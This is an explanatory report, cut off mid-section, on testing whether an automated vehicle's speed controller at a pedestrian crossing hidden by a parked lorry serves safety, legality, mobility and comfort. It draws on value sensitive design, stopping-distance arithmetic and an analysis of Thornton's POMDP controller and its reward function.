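# Testing whether an automated vehicle's controller realises the values it was designed for: simulation data, road data and studies with people

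## What is being checked: values, designs and evidence

An automated vehicle is one in which software does some or all of the driving. Suppose such a car approaches a pedestrian crossing on a two-lane road, and a parked lorry hides part of the crossing from the car's sensors. Engineers call this blind spot an occlusion. The car's designers want it to be safe for anyone who steps out from behind the lorry, to yield where the law requires, and to avoid crawling past every parked vehicle as if someone were always there. The field calls these values safety, legality and mobility. The designers write software to serve all three, and someone then has to test whether it does.

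Checking this takes some care because no sensor measures safety directly. Logs contain speeds, distances and braking rates, and people who were at the crossing can report what they felt. Evaluators have to relate these records to the values the designers wanted the vehicle to realise.

### Value sensitive design

Value sensitive design is an established method for starting a design from values. Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, date its emergence to the 1990s, with roots in work that Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn published in 1992. The standard introduction, *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, defines a value broadly as "what a person or group of people consider important in life", which includes morning tea as well as privacy.

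Designers who follow the method carry out three kinds of investigation and repeat them as the design changes. In a conceptual investigation, they ask whom the design affects, which values matter to those people, and what to do when the values conflict. Their answers to these questions are called a conceptualisation. In a technical investigation, they ask which properties of the technology support or hinder a given value, and what they could build to support it better. In an empirical investigation, they study people through interviews, surveys, experiments, observation or physiological measurements.

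Friedman and colleagues call work technical if it studies the technology and empirical if it studies people or social systems. This distinction is awkward for a car, because measuring how far from a pedestrian it stops is empirical in the everyday sense but looks more like technical work on their definition, since the thing measured is a machine. Assessing value realisation, meaning the degree to which the built vehicle's behaviour serves the values in the conceptualisation, requires both technical and empirical evidence.

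An early project on web browsers shows how the investigations inform one another. Friedman and her collaborators wanted browsers to support informed consent to cookies, the small files that websites store on a user's computer. They first identified five criteria for informed consent: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They used these criteria to assess five years of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, and found that in 1999 both browsers still accepted all cookies by default. They then redesigned the Mozilla browser so that users could see each cookie arrive and deal with it immediately. While building it, they found through evaluations with users that people who face constant consent requests stop reading them and click by rote, at which point their consent means little. The conceptual work had missed this problem, so the team changed the browser and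 added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to its account of informed consent.

Designers using this method are also meant to consider people other than the customer. Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues (2024), in *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design*, define direct stakeholders as the people who will use a product; indirect stakeholders include bystanders affected by its use. At the crossing, the car's occupants are direct stakeholders and the pedestrian is an indirect one. Kapania, Govindarajan and colleagues (2019), in *A Hybrid Control Design for Autonomous Vehicles at Uncontrolled Intersections*, add the other vehicles in the traffic stream. Umbrello and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability*, also classify pedestrians as indirect stakeholders, but they count the car's designers and engineers as direct stakeholders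 too and note that the groups change with the scenario.

The distinction matters for testing because the groups want different things from the same manoeuvre. A slow approach protects the pedestrian but delays the occupants and the driver behind. A survey of satisfied passengers would miss the pedestrian, who carries most of the physical risk and never chose the car.

### Before building and after

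Before they build, designers can use empirical work to find out what people value and how people rank those values. Once there is a design to test, they can use empirical work to find out whether it supports those values.

Graubohm, Schräder and Maurer (2020), in *Value Sensitive Design in the Development of Driverless Vehicles*, place two kinds of study with people on a diagram of how engineers develop an automated vehicle. Their example is a driverless family car that is planned to monitor passengers' health in case of an emergency. In the concept phase, the designers may suspect that monitoring threatens privacy, and a study of likely users can show whether those users share the worry and how much it matters to them. Later, people try a prototype, a simulation or an early sample, and the investigators ask whether the design captures the values as intended. By 2020 the team had listed stakeholders,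 values and likely conflicts, but it was still planning its interviews and had not reached either kind of study.

This report is about the later use, testing the built design. Data from the earlier stage cannot replace that test. If residents rank safety above speed, that is a reason to build a cautious car, but it does not show that the finished car is cautious. A perfect stopping record, in turn, does not show that residents would accept the delays that came with it. Gammon and colleagues, writing about teaching, argue that only empirical work with real stakeholders can determine whether a design supports its intended values, which is why students in a classroom can rarely do it properly. When the design does not match the conceptual results, Umbrello and Yampolskiy have the designers return to the conceptual investigation to work out how it could match them better.

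### The Stanford modification

Thornton, Lewis and colleagues at Stanford University brought the method to vehicle control in *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (2018). They observe that human drivers balance safety, legality and mobility, and they expect the public to judge automated vehicles by similar values. To connect those values to engineering specifications, they applied a modified form of value sensitive design to the hidden crossing. They then computed a speed controller and ran it in real time on an experimental vehicle on a closed course. They present the work as a first iteration.

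Sarah Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), which J. Christian Gerdes supervised, contains two iterations of value sensitive design. For Friedman, Kahn and Borning, evaluating a finished design is one of several uses of empirical work. Thornton adopts the method to determine how successfully an algorithm captures human values, so evaluation is part of her purpose from the start.

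Designers can then use what they learn from testing one version when they design the next. For example, in a preliminary paper on the same kind of crossing, *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, Thornton (2018) found that her controller was too cautious to get past the parked vehicle and concluded that its model of the sensor readings needed improvement.

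To learn anything from a bad result, though, engineers need to know which part of the software was supposed to serve which value. According to Graubohm and colleagues' summary, Gerdes, Thornton and Jason Millar wrote in a 2019 chapter that human values are not a common language in engineering discussions, and that engineers should map design parameters to values so that they can argue how the system captures each one.

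### Controllers, rewards and hidden states

A controller is the software that turns what the vehicle senses into steering, braking and acceleration. It runs in a loop, computing a command from the latest estimates of where things are, then computing another from new sensor estimates after the car has moved. Kapania and colleagues wrote a fairly readable controller, with four modes, for a crossing where the car can detect the pedestrian. Normally the car drives at the speed limit. When a pedestrian starts to move towards the crossing, the car carries on if it will get there more than four seconds before the pedestrian reaches its lane. Otherwise it brakes gently, or hard if gentle braking would not stop it in time. If even hard braking would come too late, it speeds up to get clear. An engineer can point to the line of this program where avoiding a collision takes priority over comfort.

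Designers can also supply a reward function instead of writing the branches themselves. The function gives a number to each combination of situation and action, higher for what the designers want, and an algorithm searches for the behaviour that collects the largest total over time. Kapania and colleagues describe the reward in Thornton's crossing controller as a sum of four terms. The legality and safety terms encourage the car to stop when a pedestrian is in the crossing, the efficiency term favours speed when nobody is there, and the smoothness term discourages abrupt changes in acceleration. The relative sizes of the terms determine what the car does when the values conflict, so driving through may score best if the penalty for failing to yield is small enough.

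A few numbers therefore encode many of the ethical choices. In her thesis, Thornton pairs fixed rules with deontological ethics, which holds that some acts are required or forbidden whatever their results, and costs with consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. She then uses virtue ethics, which starts from good character, to help choose the relative weights. Roff (2018) argues in *The folly of trolleys* that design choices within the mathematics of these vehicles matter far more morally than the trolley problem, the puzzle about whom a vehicle should hit when it must hit somebody.

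A high total reward can mislead anyone testing such a controller. It shows that the car does well by the formula its designers wrote, but not whether that formula was a good statement of what they valued.

At the hidden crossing, the controller has to act even though its sensors can't detect whether anyone is behind the lorry. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model for choosing actions when the true state is known only as probabilities. The designers specify the possible states (here, the car's position and speed, and whether a pedestrian is crossing), the available actions, how each action tends to change the state, and how likely each sensor reading is in each state. The controller updates its set of probabilities over the states, called its belief, after every sensor reading, then picks the action with the highest expected reward under that belief. A ten per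 cent chance of a pedestrian can therefore slow the car even when the sensors have detected nobody. There are often too many possible beliefs to compute an exact solution, so designers use approximations, and the resulting behaviour may not be the best available even by the designers' own reward function.

### Three questions about one car

With these pieces in place, "does the controller realise its values?" comes apart into three questions:

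- Does the software meet its specification? The specification is a set of requirements, and a requirement is a statement about the vehicle's behaviour, derived from a value, that a test can find true or false.
- Does the specification express the values?
- Does the resulting behaviour serve them?

Engineers have good tools for checking software against a specification, but a controller can pass that check and still fail the people it affects. Thornton's preliminary paper gives an example, although she presents it as a comparison between controllers and draws no general lesson about specifications. Alongside her POMDP controller, she tested a much simpler one that divides the road ahead into small squares, counts the squares the sensors cannot observe, and lowers the speed as the count rises, in ten steps between full speed and a standstill. In her simulation, a pedestrian stood in the crossing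 behind the parked vehicle. The car slowed for the occlusion, as its rule required, but then sped up again and narrowly missed the pedestrian.

The car failed to yield to a person in a crossing and came close to hitting them, so it served neither legality nor safety. But the software followed its rule, so that result doesn't point to a bug. Because there was no collision, a tester who checked only the rule or counted only collisions would have passed it.

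The fault lies in the specification, so better code would not have helped. The designers wrote a rule that calls for a lower speed where the road is hidden from view, but they left out the possibility that someone might be standing there. Thornton notes that adjusting the rule's steps and limits would probably fit it to one scenario and not carry over to others.

A specification can also express the values quite well and still produce bad behaviour, because it rests on assumptions about the world. Kapania and colleagues require their car to avoid collisions whatever gap in traffic a pedestrian chooses to step into, which seems a fair statement of safety. They tested it on simulated pedestrians who cross at a constant 1.2 metres per second, but some real pedestrians run or turn back halfway. A controller could meet the requirement in every simulated run and still fail with those people. Finding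 this problem requires comparing the simulated pedestrians with real ones, because no inspection of the code would reveal it.

A car can also fail the engineers' check in a way that may help the pedestrian, for example by braking a little earlier than its specification allows. The deviation is still worth fixing, because the next one may harm the pedestrian.

### Why evaluation is a "grand challenge"

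Value sensitive design is several decades old but has no settled way of testing its results, as its own practitioners have said. In November 2016, 41 researchers met for a week at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to plan the method's next decade. *Eight grand challenges for value sensitive design from the 2016 Lorentz workshop* (Friedman, Harbers and colleagues, 2021) reports the outcome and lists "Evaluating Value Sensitive Design" as the second challenge. That challenge was not among the fifteen that Friedman and David Hendry listed in 2015.

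Friedman and the philosopher Pieter Vermaas wrote the entry, and their explanation is mostly historical. When the method was new, many people claimed that designers could not work explicitly with values, so any finished project counted as a success, including the cookie project. A finished project shows that the work can be done, but it is little evidence of whether anyone was better off. Friedman and Vermaas write that as the method matured, the question became how to do it well and what its impacts are. They ask for a shared collection of projects that includes failures, since collections of case studies in design research typically contain only successes.

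They also keep the judgement of one project apart from the judgement of the method. A project aims to support certain values, and investigators can test whether it does. If it does not, the method may be to blame, but so may an unskilful designer, a careless application of the method or a badly framed project. For the method as a whole they suggest four strategies:

- showing that it yields designs that support moral values across many domains
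- showing that stakeholders find the results more acceptable than those of standard design processes
- succeeding where standard processes have failed
- convincing particular audiences that it works

The last of these seems weak as evidence, since people can be convinced of a method that does not work.

Testing a single controller is a smaller job than testing the method used to design it, but Friedman and colleagues list even the smaller job, assessing whether a project realises its aim of supporting specific values, as an open question. A poor result at the crossing would count against the controller without settling whether the method works. A good result would vindicate the method only if another team had designed a controller for the same crossing without it and done worse. The closest example is the four-mode controller of Kapania and colleagues, which they compared directly with Thornton's.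 But they developed their requirements by extending her specifications, so the comparison cannot isolate what the method contributed.

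## Turning each value into a claim that data could refute

No log file could refute the claim that a car is safe at crossings. If the car stops two metres short of a pedestrian, one engineer can call the result safe and another can call it a near miss, without either misusing the word "safe". Evaluators need a narrower claim that both engineers would have to judge the same way after seeing the data.

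### From value to threshold

Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, argues that values are too general and abstract to guide design directly, and proposes a values hierarchy to make them specific. A value sits at the top. Beneath it are norms, which spell out what respecting the value means in a given context, and beneath the norms are design requirements. He describes the hierarchy as a tool for designers, but requirements are also what testers check, so evaluators can extend it into a test plan:

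1. Name the value and whose it is.
2. State the norm it implies in this situation.
3. Derive a requirement from the norm.
4. Choose a proxy measure, a quantity that instruments or people can record and that stands in for the value.
5. Set the pass threshold before collecting any data.

IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European smart-farming project, describes each move down the hierarchy as a translation. In its example, the value is users' autonomy, one norm is not to steer their decisions, and one requirement is to always show them the available options. Another designer could accept the same value and norm but write a different requirement, because none of these steps is a deduction. A team therefore has to give its reasons at each step, since a later reader cannot deduce them.

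The fifth step guards against choosing a threshold to fit the results. Suppose a team sets no threshold in advance, and the worst run ends with the car 40 centimetres from a pedestrian. After a year's work on the controller, the team will probably find reasons why 40 centimetres is enough.

Van de Poel suggests also working up the hierarchy, by starting from a requirement and asking why anyone would want it. For example, Kapania and colleagues list a smoothness term in Thornton's reward function. Safety, legality and mobility do not obviously explain this term. It is most likely there for the comfort of the people in the car, so comfort belongs in the test plan too.

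For the hidden crossing, the plan might look like this:

| Value, and whose | Norm | Requirement | Proxy measure | Pass threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety (pedestrian) | Do not approach a hidden person too fast to stop | Until the sensors can see the whole crossing, the car can stop before reaching it | Stopping margin: distance to the crossing minus stopping distance at the current speed | At least 1 m throughout every run |
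| Legality (pedestrian and the public) | Yield to people in the crossing | The car does not enter the crossing while a pedestrian is in it | Number of such entries | Zero |
| Mobility (occupants and drivers behind) | Do not delay people without a reason | When the crossing is empty, the car gets past the lorry promptly | Time to cover the 60 m approach and crossing | At most 12 s |
| Comfort (occupants) | Do not jolt people without a reason | When the crossing is empty, the car brakes gently | Hardest braking in the run | At most 2 m/s² |

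The thresholds are examples, and a real team would have to justify each one. But a single bad run could refute the claim in any row, which is not true of "the car is safe".

Writing the rows first also shows a team which runs it needs. The mobility and comfort rows apply only when nobody is crossing. In Thornton's preliminary simulations, a pedestrian stood in the crossing in both scenarios, so neither could test the car on those two rows.

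### Where the safety threshold comes from

The stopping margin depends on how far the car travels before it can stop. If v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the rate of braking, the stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/(2a)

The first term is the distance the car covers at full speed during the delay. The second is the distance it covers while braking steadily to a stop, which takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2.

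Thornton's preliminary model gives two speeds to try. Its top speed is 10 m/s (36 km/h), and its reward function penalises the car for exceeding 6 m/s when it cannot see a pedestrian crossing. The model's path is 60 m long. A delay of 0.3 s and braking at 5 m/s² are assumptions added here for the arithmetic.

| Speed | Distance during the delay | Distance while braking | Stopping distance | Time to cover 60 m |
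|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 3 m | 10 m | 13 m | 6 s |
| 6 m/s | 1.8 m | 3.6 m | 5.4 m | 10 s |

Slowing by 40 per cent, from 10 m/s to 6 m/s, cuts the stopping distance by nearly 60 per cent, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed. To keep the 1 m margin, the car must be able to see the whole crossing from 14 m away at 10 m/s, but only from 6.4 m away at 6 m/s. At 6.4 m, it has a much better view past the lorry.

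If a pedestrian steps out 5.4 m ahead, the slower car stops just in time. The faster car travels 3 m before its brakes act, which leaves 2.4 m to slow down, and it reaches the pedestrian at about 8.7 m/s.

Holding 6 m/s for the full 60 m takes the car 10 seconds, 4 more than at 10 m/s. A better controller would lose less time. If it slowed only for the last 20 m, the stretch would take a little over 7 seconds, ignoring the time spent slowing down. The comfort row limits how late the car can start braking, since at 2 m/s² it needs 16 m to slow from 10 to 6 m/s.

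These figures depend on the assumed delay and braking. On a slippery road that allowed only 3 m/s², the stopping distances would be 19.7 m and 7.8 m. A spreadsheet that still assumed 5 m/s² would show a comfortable margin for a car that could not stop in time. The requirement should state the road conditions it covers, and the braking value should come from measurements on the real vehicle.

### What the law requires

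Legality seems the easiest value to test because legislators have already written the rules down, but only some of those rules are easy to check. A log shows whether the car exceeded a speed limit. But the Uniform Vehicle Code, the model text from which US states draw much of their traffic law, also forbids driving faster than is "reasonable and prudent" given "actual and potential hazards", and no sensor records whether a speed is prudent. A person behind a lorry is presumably a potential hazard, so a car could break the law at the hidden crossing while staying under the limit.

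In *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022) try to turn such phrases into engineering requirements. Their group includes Gerdes, who supervised Thornton's thesis. They begin with the duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable care not to harm other road users. An automated vehicle should keep this duty to everyone, even when breaching it towards one person would resolve a conflict with another.

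They translate the duty of care into a distance that a tester can check. The "duty of care envelope" around the vehicle is the smallest acceptable gap to another road user, given the vehicle's speed, the road surface and how that person might reasonably act. They caution against making the envelope too large, because a car designed to allow for extreme behaviour from everyone loses mobility and may rule out manoeuvres that would have avoided a collision.

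The lorry raises a second legal question, since the car may have to cross the centre line to get round it. If the requirement were never to cross the line, the car would either get stuck or fail the test for driving sensibly. D'Amato and colleagues distinguish explicit rules, which the vehicle should follow, from rules that call for judgement. If the code lets drivers cross the line to avoid an obstruction, they would let the software treat a double-parked vehicle as an obstruction and pass it when that is reasonably safe.

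In an emergency, they would allow the vehicle to break even an explicit rule on four conditions: a collision is imminent, no lawful manoeuvre would avoid it, obeying the rule would do more harm than breaking it, and the manoeuvre does not breach the duty owed to anyone else. In their example, a pedestrian suddenly enters the road in front of the car. The car may swerve across a double yellow line if the oncoming lane is empty, but should stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can if another car is coming.

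Counting line crossings would not distinguish between those two swerves. To judge them, evaluators need to know where the other road users were, what collision the software predicted and what alternatives it had. They also need to know what the car's sensors could detect. D'Amato and colleagues note that moving into a hidden area may be negligent where moving into a visibly empty one would be justified.

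The answer can also differ between states. A Texas court held that a driver may leave the lane to some degree to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. A Florida court read the state's code strictly and found that stopping more than 12 inches from the kerb justified a police stop. Neither ruling binds other states, so a legality requirement should specify where it applies.

In *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes (2023) argues that the duty of care already answers the question of how safe is safe enough. He accepts that developers must translate reasonableness into engineering terms, and would give them some freedom in how they do so. Two companies could then test the same manoeuvre against different distance thresholds and reach opposite conclusions, each based on a defensible reading of the law.

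Researchers also disagree about how strictly the car should obey the law. In Stanford HAI's interview *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), Gerdes says that avoiding a collision should be the only basis for breaking the law, and he rejects the idea that an automated car may speed because people do. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025) draws on interviews with experts to propose a looser framework, which permits limited, justified deviations when strict compliance would undermine key values. If local law made no exception for obstructions, a car that crept over a solid line to pass the lorry would fail under Gerdes's norm but might pass under the looser framework. More data would not settle which norm is right, so the team has to choose one before the test and state its choice.

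### How a proxy fails its value

A car that never leaves its parking space has no collisions, so a collision count alone would rank it as the safest car, even though it is useless for getting anywhere. The collision count is still worth keeping, but it has to be paired with the mobility row, where the parked car would fail.

Collision counts can also hide differences between cars that do move. *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance System for Scenarios with Occlusions* (2019) describes a planner that, like Thornton's, treats the problem as a POMDP, with a separate automatic emergency brake as a backup. The experiments used scenarios from Euro NCAP, the European car safety testing programme. With some settings, the car drove conservatively and never needed the emergency brake. With others, it passed roadside obstacles faster and always needed the emergency brake to avoid a collision. Collision counts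 would not distinguish these settings, even though with the faster ones the pedestrian's life depends on the emergency brake working every time. Counting emergency interventions as well would show the difference.

A proxy for comfort or safety can also fail by recording the wrong person's experience. Suppose a car approaches at 10 m/s (36 km/h), starts braking 14 m from a pedestrian in the crossing and stops 1 m short. The car has kept its margin and yielded as the law requires, but the pedestrian saw no sign of slowing until the last couple of seconds and may well have jumped back. Accelerometers in the car measure how hard the occupants lurched forward, not how the pedestrian felt. Perceived safety, meaning how safe a person reports feeling, therefore needs its own row and evidence from asking pedestrians.

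One way to find such gaps before testing is to try to invent a bad car that would pass and a good car that would fail. The parked car and the car that makes a frightening stop are bad cars that would pass. If the 12-second limit applied to every run, a good car that waited properly for a slow pedestrian would fail on mobility, so the requirement covers only an empty crossing.

### Why the controller's own score is weak evidence

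The reward function that a controller maximises can also be used to score it, but any mistake in the function carries over into the score. Thornton presents her penalty for driving faster than 6 m/s as a simple way to discourage speeding past the occlusion, and does not derive the threshold from a stopping distance. If 6 m/s is too fast for a wet road, a car that drives at 6 m/s in the rain still loses no points for its speed.

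The formula is also an unfair basis for comparing the controller with a rival controller or a human driver, because only this controller was optimised to score well on it. A higher score may show only that the optimisation worked. That helps engineers debug the optimisation, but it is not evidence of how the controller's behaviour affects the pedestrian.

The formula may even rank outcomes in the wrong order. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) checks published reward functions by comparing a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. The paper assumes that any reasonable group of stakeholders would prefer the parked car. Of the nine reward functions for which both scores could be estimated, seven gave the crash the higher score.

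For example, if a car earns one point per metre and loses 50 for a collision, it can drive 100 m, crash, and finish 50 points ahead of a car that never moved. This check takes almost no effort, and it tests the formula against a preference from outside it. The crossing tests need the same independence. Stopping margins, entries into the crossing and pedestrians' reports can all contradict the designers' claims, provided that the evaluators don't take their thresholds from the reward function.

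### Deriving requirements in practice

Graubohm and colleagues took the first three steps for their driverless family car. They assigned twelve values to passengers, from safety to the feel of the materials, and shorter lists to other groups. Then they noted which values each planned function would serve or impair. Letting people out only at suitable spots, for example, serves safety and accessibility but restricts freedom. It could raise trust, or lower it if a passenger feels trapped while the car looks for somewhere to stop.

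Their clearest derivation concerns health monitoring. From a decision not to store health data, because of privacy concerns, they derive the requirement that "the system shall delete health data of passengers after their ride is completed". A tester can check this by taking a ride and then inspecting the memory. However, the requirement is weaker than the original decision because it allows storage until the ride ends.

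Van de Poel separates three conceptions of privacy: keeping information secret, letting people control who receives it, and letting it flow only where the context makes that appropriate, as from patient to doctor. The requirement to delete data after the ride mainly serves secrecy. A car could meet it even if the passenger never gave permission, or if readings went to control-room staff who had no need of them. Graubohm and colleagues address permission separately, proposing that monitoring stay off until a new user agrees to it. Without that second requirement, a perfect deletion record would be little evidence that passengers had any control.

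In *A Framework for Addressing Ethical Considerations in the Engineering of Automated Vehicles*, Millar, Paz and colleagues (2020) studied whether engineers could do the early steps themselves. They ran a four-hour workshop at Stanford for 16 people from companies connected with the automated vehicle industry, most of them engineers. The task closely resembled the hidden crossing. A car is 100 feet from a crosswalk where the speed limit is 25 mph, and a pedestrian at the edge has a 20 per cent chance of stepping into it. Participants received California's crosswalk law and curves for stopping distance and injury.

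At first, small groups spent about 15 minutes on the problem without guidance. The researchers then led them through a series of short exercises:

- listing at least 20 stakeholders
- writing down goals and values for three to five of them
- stating where two values conflict, and why
- trying to remove the conflict, find a compromise or choose one value over the other
- sketching a solution to present to the other groups

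The researchers give the example of a conflict between the pedestrian's mobility and the passenger's. A plan like the one for the hidden crossing would miss this conflict because its mobility row covers only people in vehicles.

At 25 mph, with the same assumed delay and braking, the stopping-distance formula gives about 16 m, and the car has about 30 m. It can therefore wait more than a second before braking and still stop in time. The harder problems are deciding how early to slow for someone who will probably stay put, and how to let that person know that the car will yield.

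Millar and colleagues report that the groups' stakeholder lists grew substantially and that participants wanted to use parts of the method at work. The longer lists are unsurprising, because the instructions asked for 20 names. The evidence that participants wanted to use the method comes from a group discussion led by a member of the research team, with no comparison group and no later check on whether anyone used it. The participants' complaints are more informative. One found it easy to list stakeholders but "really difficult" to say what each of them valued. Others wanted a principled way to decide which stakeholders to consider first. Participants finished with sketches and ideas, so the study doesn't show that engineers can turn a value into a threshold.

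A formal standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000, now covers part of this work. IEEE (2022), the engineers' professional body, published it jointly with two international standards organisations. Organisations that follow it keep ethical values traceable through the operational concept (how people will use the system), the value propositions, the design features that help or hinder each value, and the ethical requirements. The standard also covers how they elicit values from stakeholders and rank them. With such a record for the crossing, a reader could trace the 1 m margin back to a pedestrian behind a lorry.

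ISO/IEC/IEEE (2022) does not supply the margin, and it states in its scope that it gives no specific guidance on designing algorithms to apply values such as fairness and privacy. Its processes run from the first concept through analysis and design, so a team following the standard would still need to add the proxy, the threshold and the date the threshold was fixed.

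## A worked case: controlling speed at a hidden pedestrian crossing

Thornton based the hidden crossing on Fremont Road, a two-lane road on the Stanford campus. In February 2018 she described her preliminary controller for it in enough detail for a reader to trace how a sensor reading leads to a speed command. She and her colleagues later used value sensitive design to develop different crossing controllers, and the February results do not show how well those worked.

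### What the controller decides

In the February design, a steering controller and a POMDP share the driving. The steering controller plans a path round the parked vehicle by model predictive control. It simulates the next stretch of road, called the prediction horizon, picks the best steering for it, carries out the first part of the plan and then plans again. The POMDP only adjusts the car's desired speed. It has eleven possible actions, which multiply that speed by a factor from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

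The state consists of the car's speed (up to 10 m/s, in steps of 1 m/s), its distance along the 60 m path (in steps of half a metre), and whether a pedestrian is crossing. That makes about 2,700 combinations. To keep the number this low, Thornton leaves out where in the crossing the pedestrian is and how fast they walk, and treats anyone in the crossing as standing still.

The sensor readings are just as sparse. A lidar, which measures distances with laser light, maps the area up to 70 m ahead of the car and 8 m to each side. The map has three tiles per metre in each direction, 10,080 in all, and marks each tile as occupied, unoccupied or unobservable. The POMDP receives only the number of unobservable tiles, sorted into ten bins between 0 and 1,800, and a yes or no from a separate pedestrian detector. Five hundred unobservable tiles over the crossing therefore produce the same reading as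 five hundred beside the road.

### From sensor readings to a belief

The controller's belief starts with a 50 per cent chance that somebody is crossing. After each reading, the controller updates the belief with this rule:

b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

Here b(s) is the old probability of state s, a is the action the car has just taken, and T is the chance that this action leads from s to the new state s′. The sum over all the old states gives the predicted probability of s′ after the action. O is the chance of getting the reading o in state s′, so multiplying by it gives more weight to states that make the reading likely. The controller then scales the results so that they add up to one.

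Thornton's O is very simple. If nobody is crossing, the model gives the detector a 50 per cent chance of reporting a pedestrian. If somebody is crossing, the model makes a detection more likely "by 30 %", which could mean that its chance rises from 50 to 65 per cent or from 50 to 80. Without the prediction step, one detection would raise a 50 per cent belief that somebody is crossing to 57 per cent in the first case and 62 in the second. One report that nobody is crossing would instead lower the belief from 50 per cent to 41 or 29.

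The count of hidden tiles seems to have no effect on the belief. If every count is equally likely whether or not somebody is crossing, as her description implies, no count is evidence either way. When the detector reports nobody, the belief would fall by the same amount whether the car had a clear view of the crossing or was behind a lorry.

A better model would account for how well the detector can see the crossing. Suppose that one crossing in ten has somebody in it, and that the detector finds 95 per cent of visible pedestrians and reports a pedestrian who isn't there 2 per cent of the time. If the view is clear, one report of nobody cuts the believed probability that somebody is there from 10 per cent to about 0.6 per cent. If the view is fully blocked, the detector would report nobody whether or not somebody was there, so the probability should stay at 10 per cent.

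To improve the observation model, Thornton proposes running many simulations with the pedestrian placed at random throughout the crossing. These could supply the missing data on how often the detector finds a pedestrian at each level of occlusion.

### What the rewards weigh

The reward function has three entries:

- +100 for reaching the end of the path
- −50 for failing to yield when a pedestrian is crossing
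- −5 for driving faster than 6 m/s when the car cannot see a pedestrian crossing

Everything else scores zero. The entries correspond roughly to mobility, legality and safety, although Thornton does not label them that way. She describes the −5 as orders of magnitude smaller than "the collision cost", but she lists no such cost, and the −50 is only ten times as large. In the function she gives, only the penalties for not yielding and for speeding protect the pedestrian.

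To read these numbers as an exchange rate between values, we need to know the length of a time step, which she doesn't give. The car collects the +100 once but can presumably incur the penalties at every step. A car that drives through an occupied crossing in one step ends up 50 points ahead of a car that waits for ever, but if it takes three steps, it ends up 50 points behind. Running the control loop twice as often would double the penalty for the same manoeuvre, even if the reward function stayed the same.

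### The approximation

Thornton approximates the solution with a method called QMDP, which starts from an easier problem in which the car always knows the true state. Solving that problem gives a number Q(s, a) for each state and action: the total reward to expect if the car takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. On the road, the controller weights these numbers by its belief and picks the action with the largest value of

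Σ b(s) Q(s, a)

The heavy computation takes place before the drive, which leaves only multiplication and addition for the car.

QMDP's drawback is that it falsely assumes all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so it places no value on the information an action might reveal. Thornton considers it well suited to the problem because the car's actions do not gather information. That is true in her model, where the probability of a reading does not depend on the action. On a real road, however, a driver can find out what is behind a lorry by edging forward.

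The same assumption can make the penalty for waiting look small. Suppose that waiting one more step at an empty crossing loses the car 5 points, because planners usually discount rewards that arrive later, and that moving when somebody is crossing loses it 50. The 5 is this report's own assumption. If p is the probability that somebody is crossing, waiting is the better choice when 50p is greater than 5(1 − p), which means when p is above about 9 per cent. After the wait, the car is still behind the lorry and can see no more than before. Unless its estimate of p has fallen below 9 per cent, waiting is again the better choice by this calculation.

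### Two scenes and three controllers

Thornton compared the POMDP with two other speed controllers, a baseline and an oracle. The baseline is the simple rule that lowers the speed as the number of hidden tiles rises. The oracle has perfect information, including about the pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle. No real car has such information, although she notes that a test team could imitate it by having the pedestrian wear a satellite positioning unit. An oracle helps evaluators tell a bad controller from an impossible scene, because if the oracle can't yield in time, they shouldn't blame the POMDP for failing to.

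In one scene, the parked vehicle hid a pedestrian standing in the crossing. The oracle yielded and was still waiting when the simulation ended after 15 seconds. Since the simulated pedestrian never moves, it would have waited indefinitely. Thornton suggests the oracle needs further information, such as a message from the pedestrian that they do not intend to cross. The baseline narrowly missed the pedestrian 7.8 seconds into the run. The POMDP slowed the car to about 2 m/s. Thornton stopped that run after 12 seconds, when the car was creeping towards the back of the parked vehicle and was already too close to steer round it.

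In the other scene, the pedestrian stood in the crossing in plain view, and all three cars stopped. The oracle behaved exactly as before. The baseline slowed for the hidden tiles and then stopped completely once the crossing fell within the prediction horizon, so it probably stopped because of the steering controller's planning rather than the tile-counting rule. The POMDP barely got the car round the parked vehicle, and its speed fluctuated before it stopped. Her plot of that run covers about 30 seconds, twice as long as the oracle's.

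Thornton does not score these runs against values, so the verdicts below are this report's. They are coarse because she reports no stopping margins and no distance for the near miss.

| Scene | Controller | Safety | Legality | Mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden pedestrian | Oracle | Good | Good | Not tested |
| Hidden pedestrian | Baseline | Bad: near miss | Bad: did not yield | Good |
| Hidden pedestrian | POMDP | No danger, but never reached the crossing | No violation, but never reached the crossing | Bad: stuck |
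| Visible pedestrian | Oracle | Good | Good | Not tested |
| Visible pedestrian | Baseline | Good | Good | Not tested |
| Visible pedestrian | POMDP | Good | Good | Doubtful: slow to get round |

The two mobility verdicts can be drawn from the hidden-pedestrian runs, even though the mobility requirement applies only to an empty crossing and no run had one. While the parked vehicle hides the pedestrian completely, the sensors return the same readings as they would at an empty crossing. The baseline and the POMDP rely only on those readings, so they would have driven the same way with nobody there. The baseline would have got past promptly, and the POMDP would have become stuck behind a lorry.

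The scene is hard because a car that can't see past the lorry has to approach an empty crossing and an occupied one in the same way, so its designers can't choose one speed for mobility and another for safety. Only the oracle can use a different speed in each case, because it has information about whether the crossing is occupied.

### Why the car got stuck

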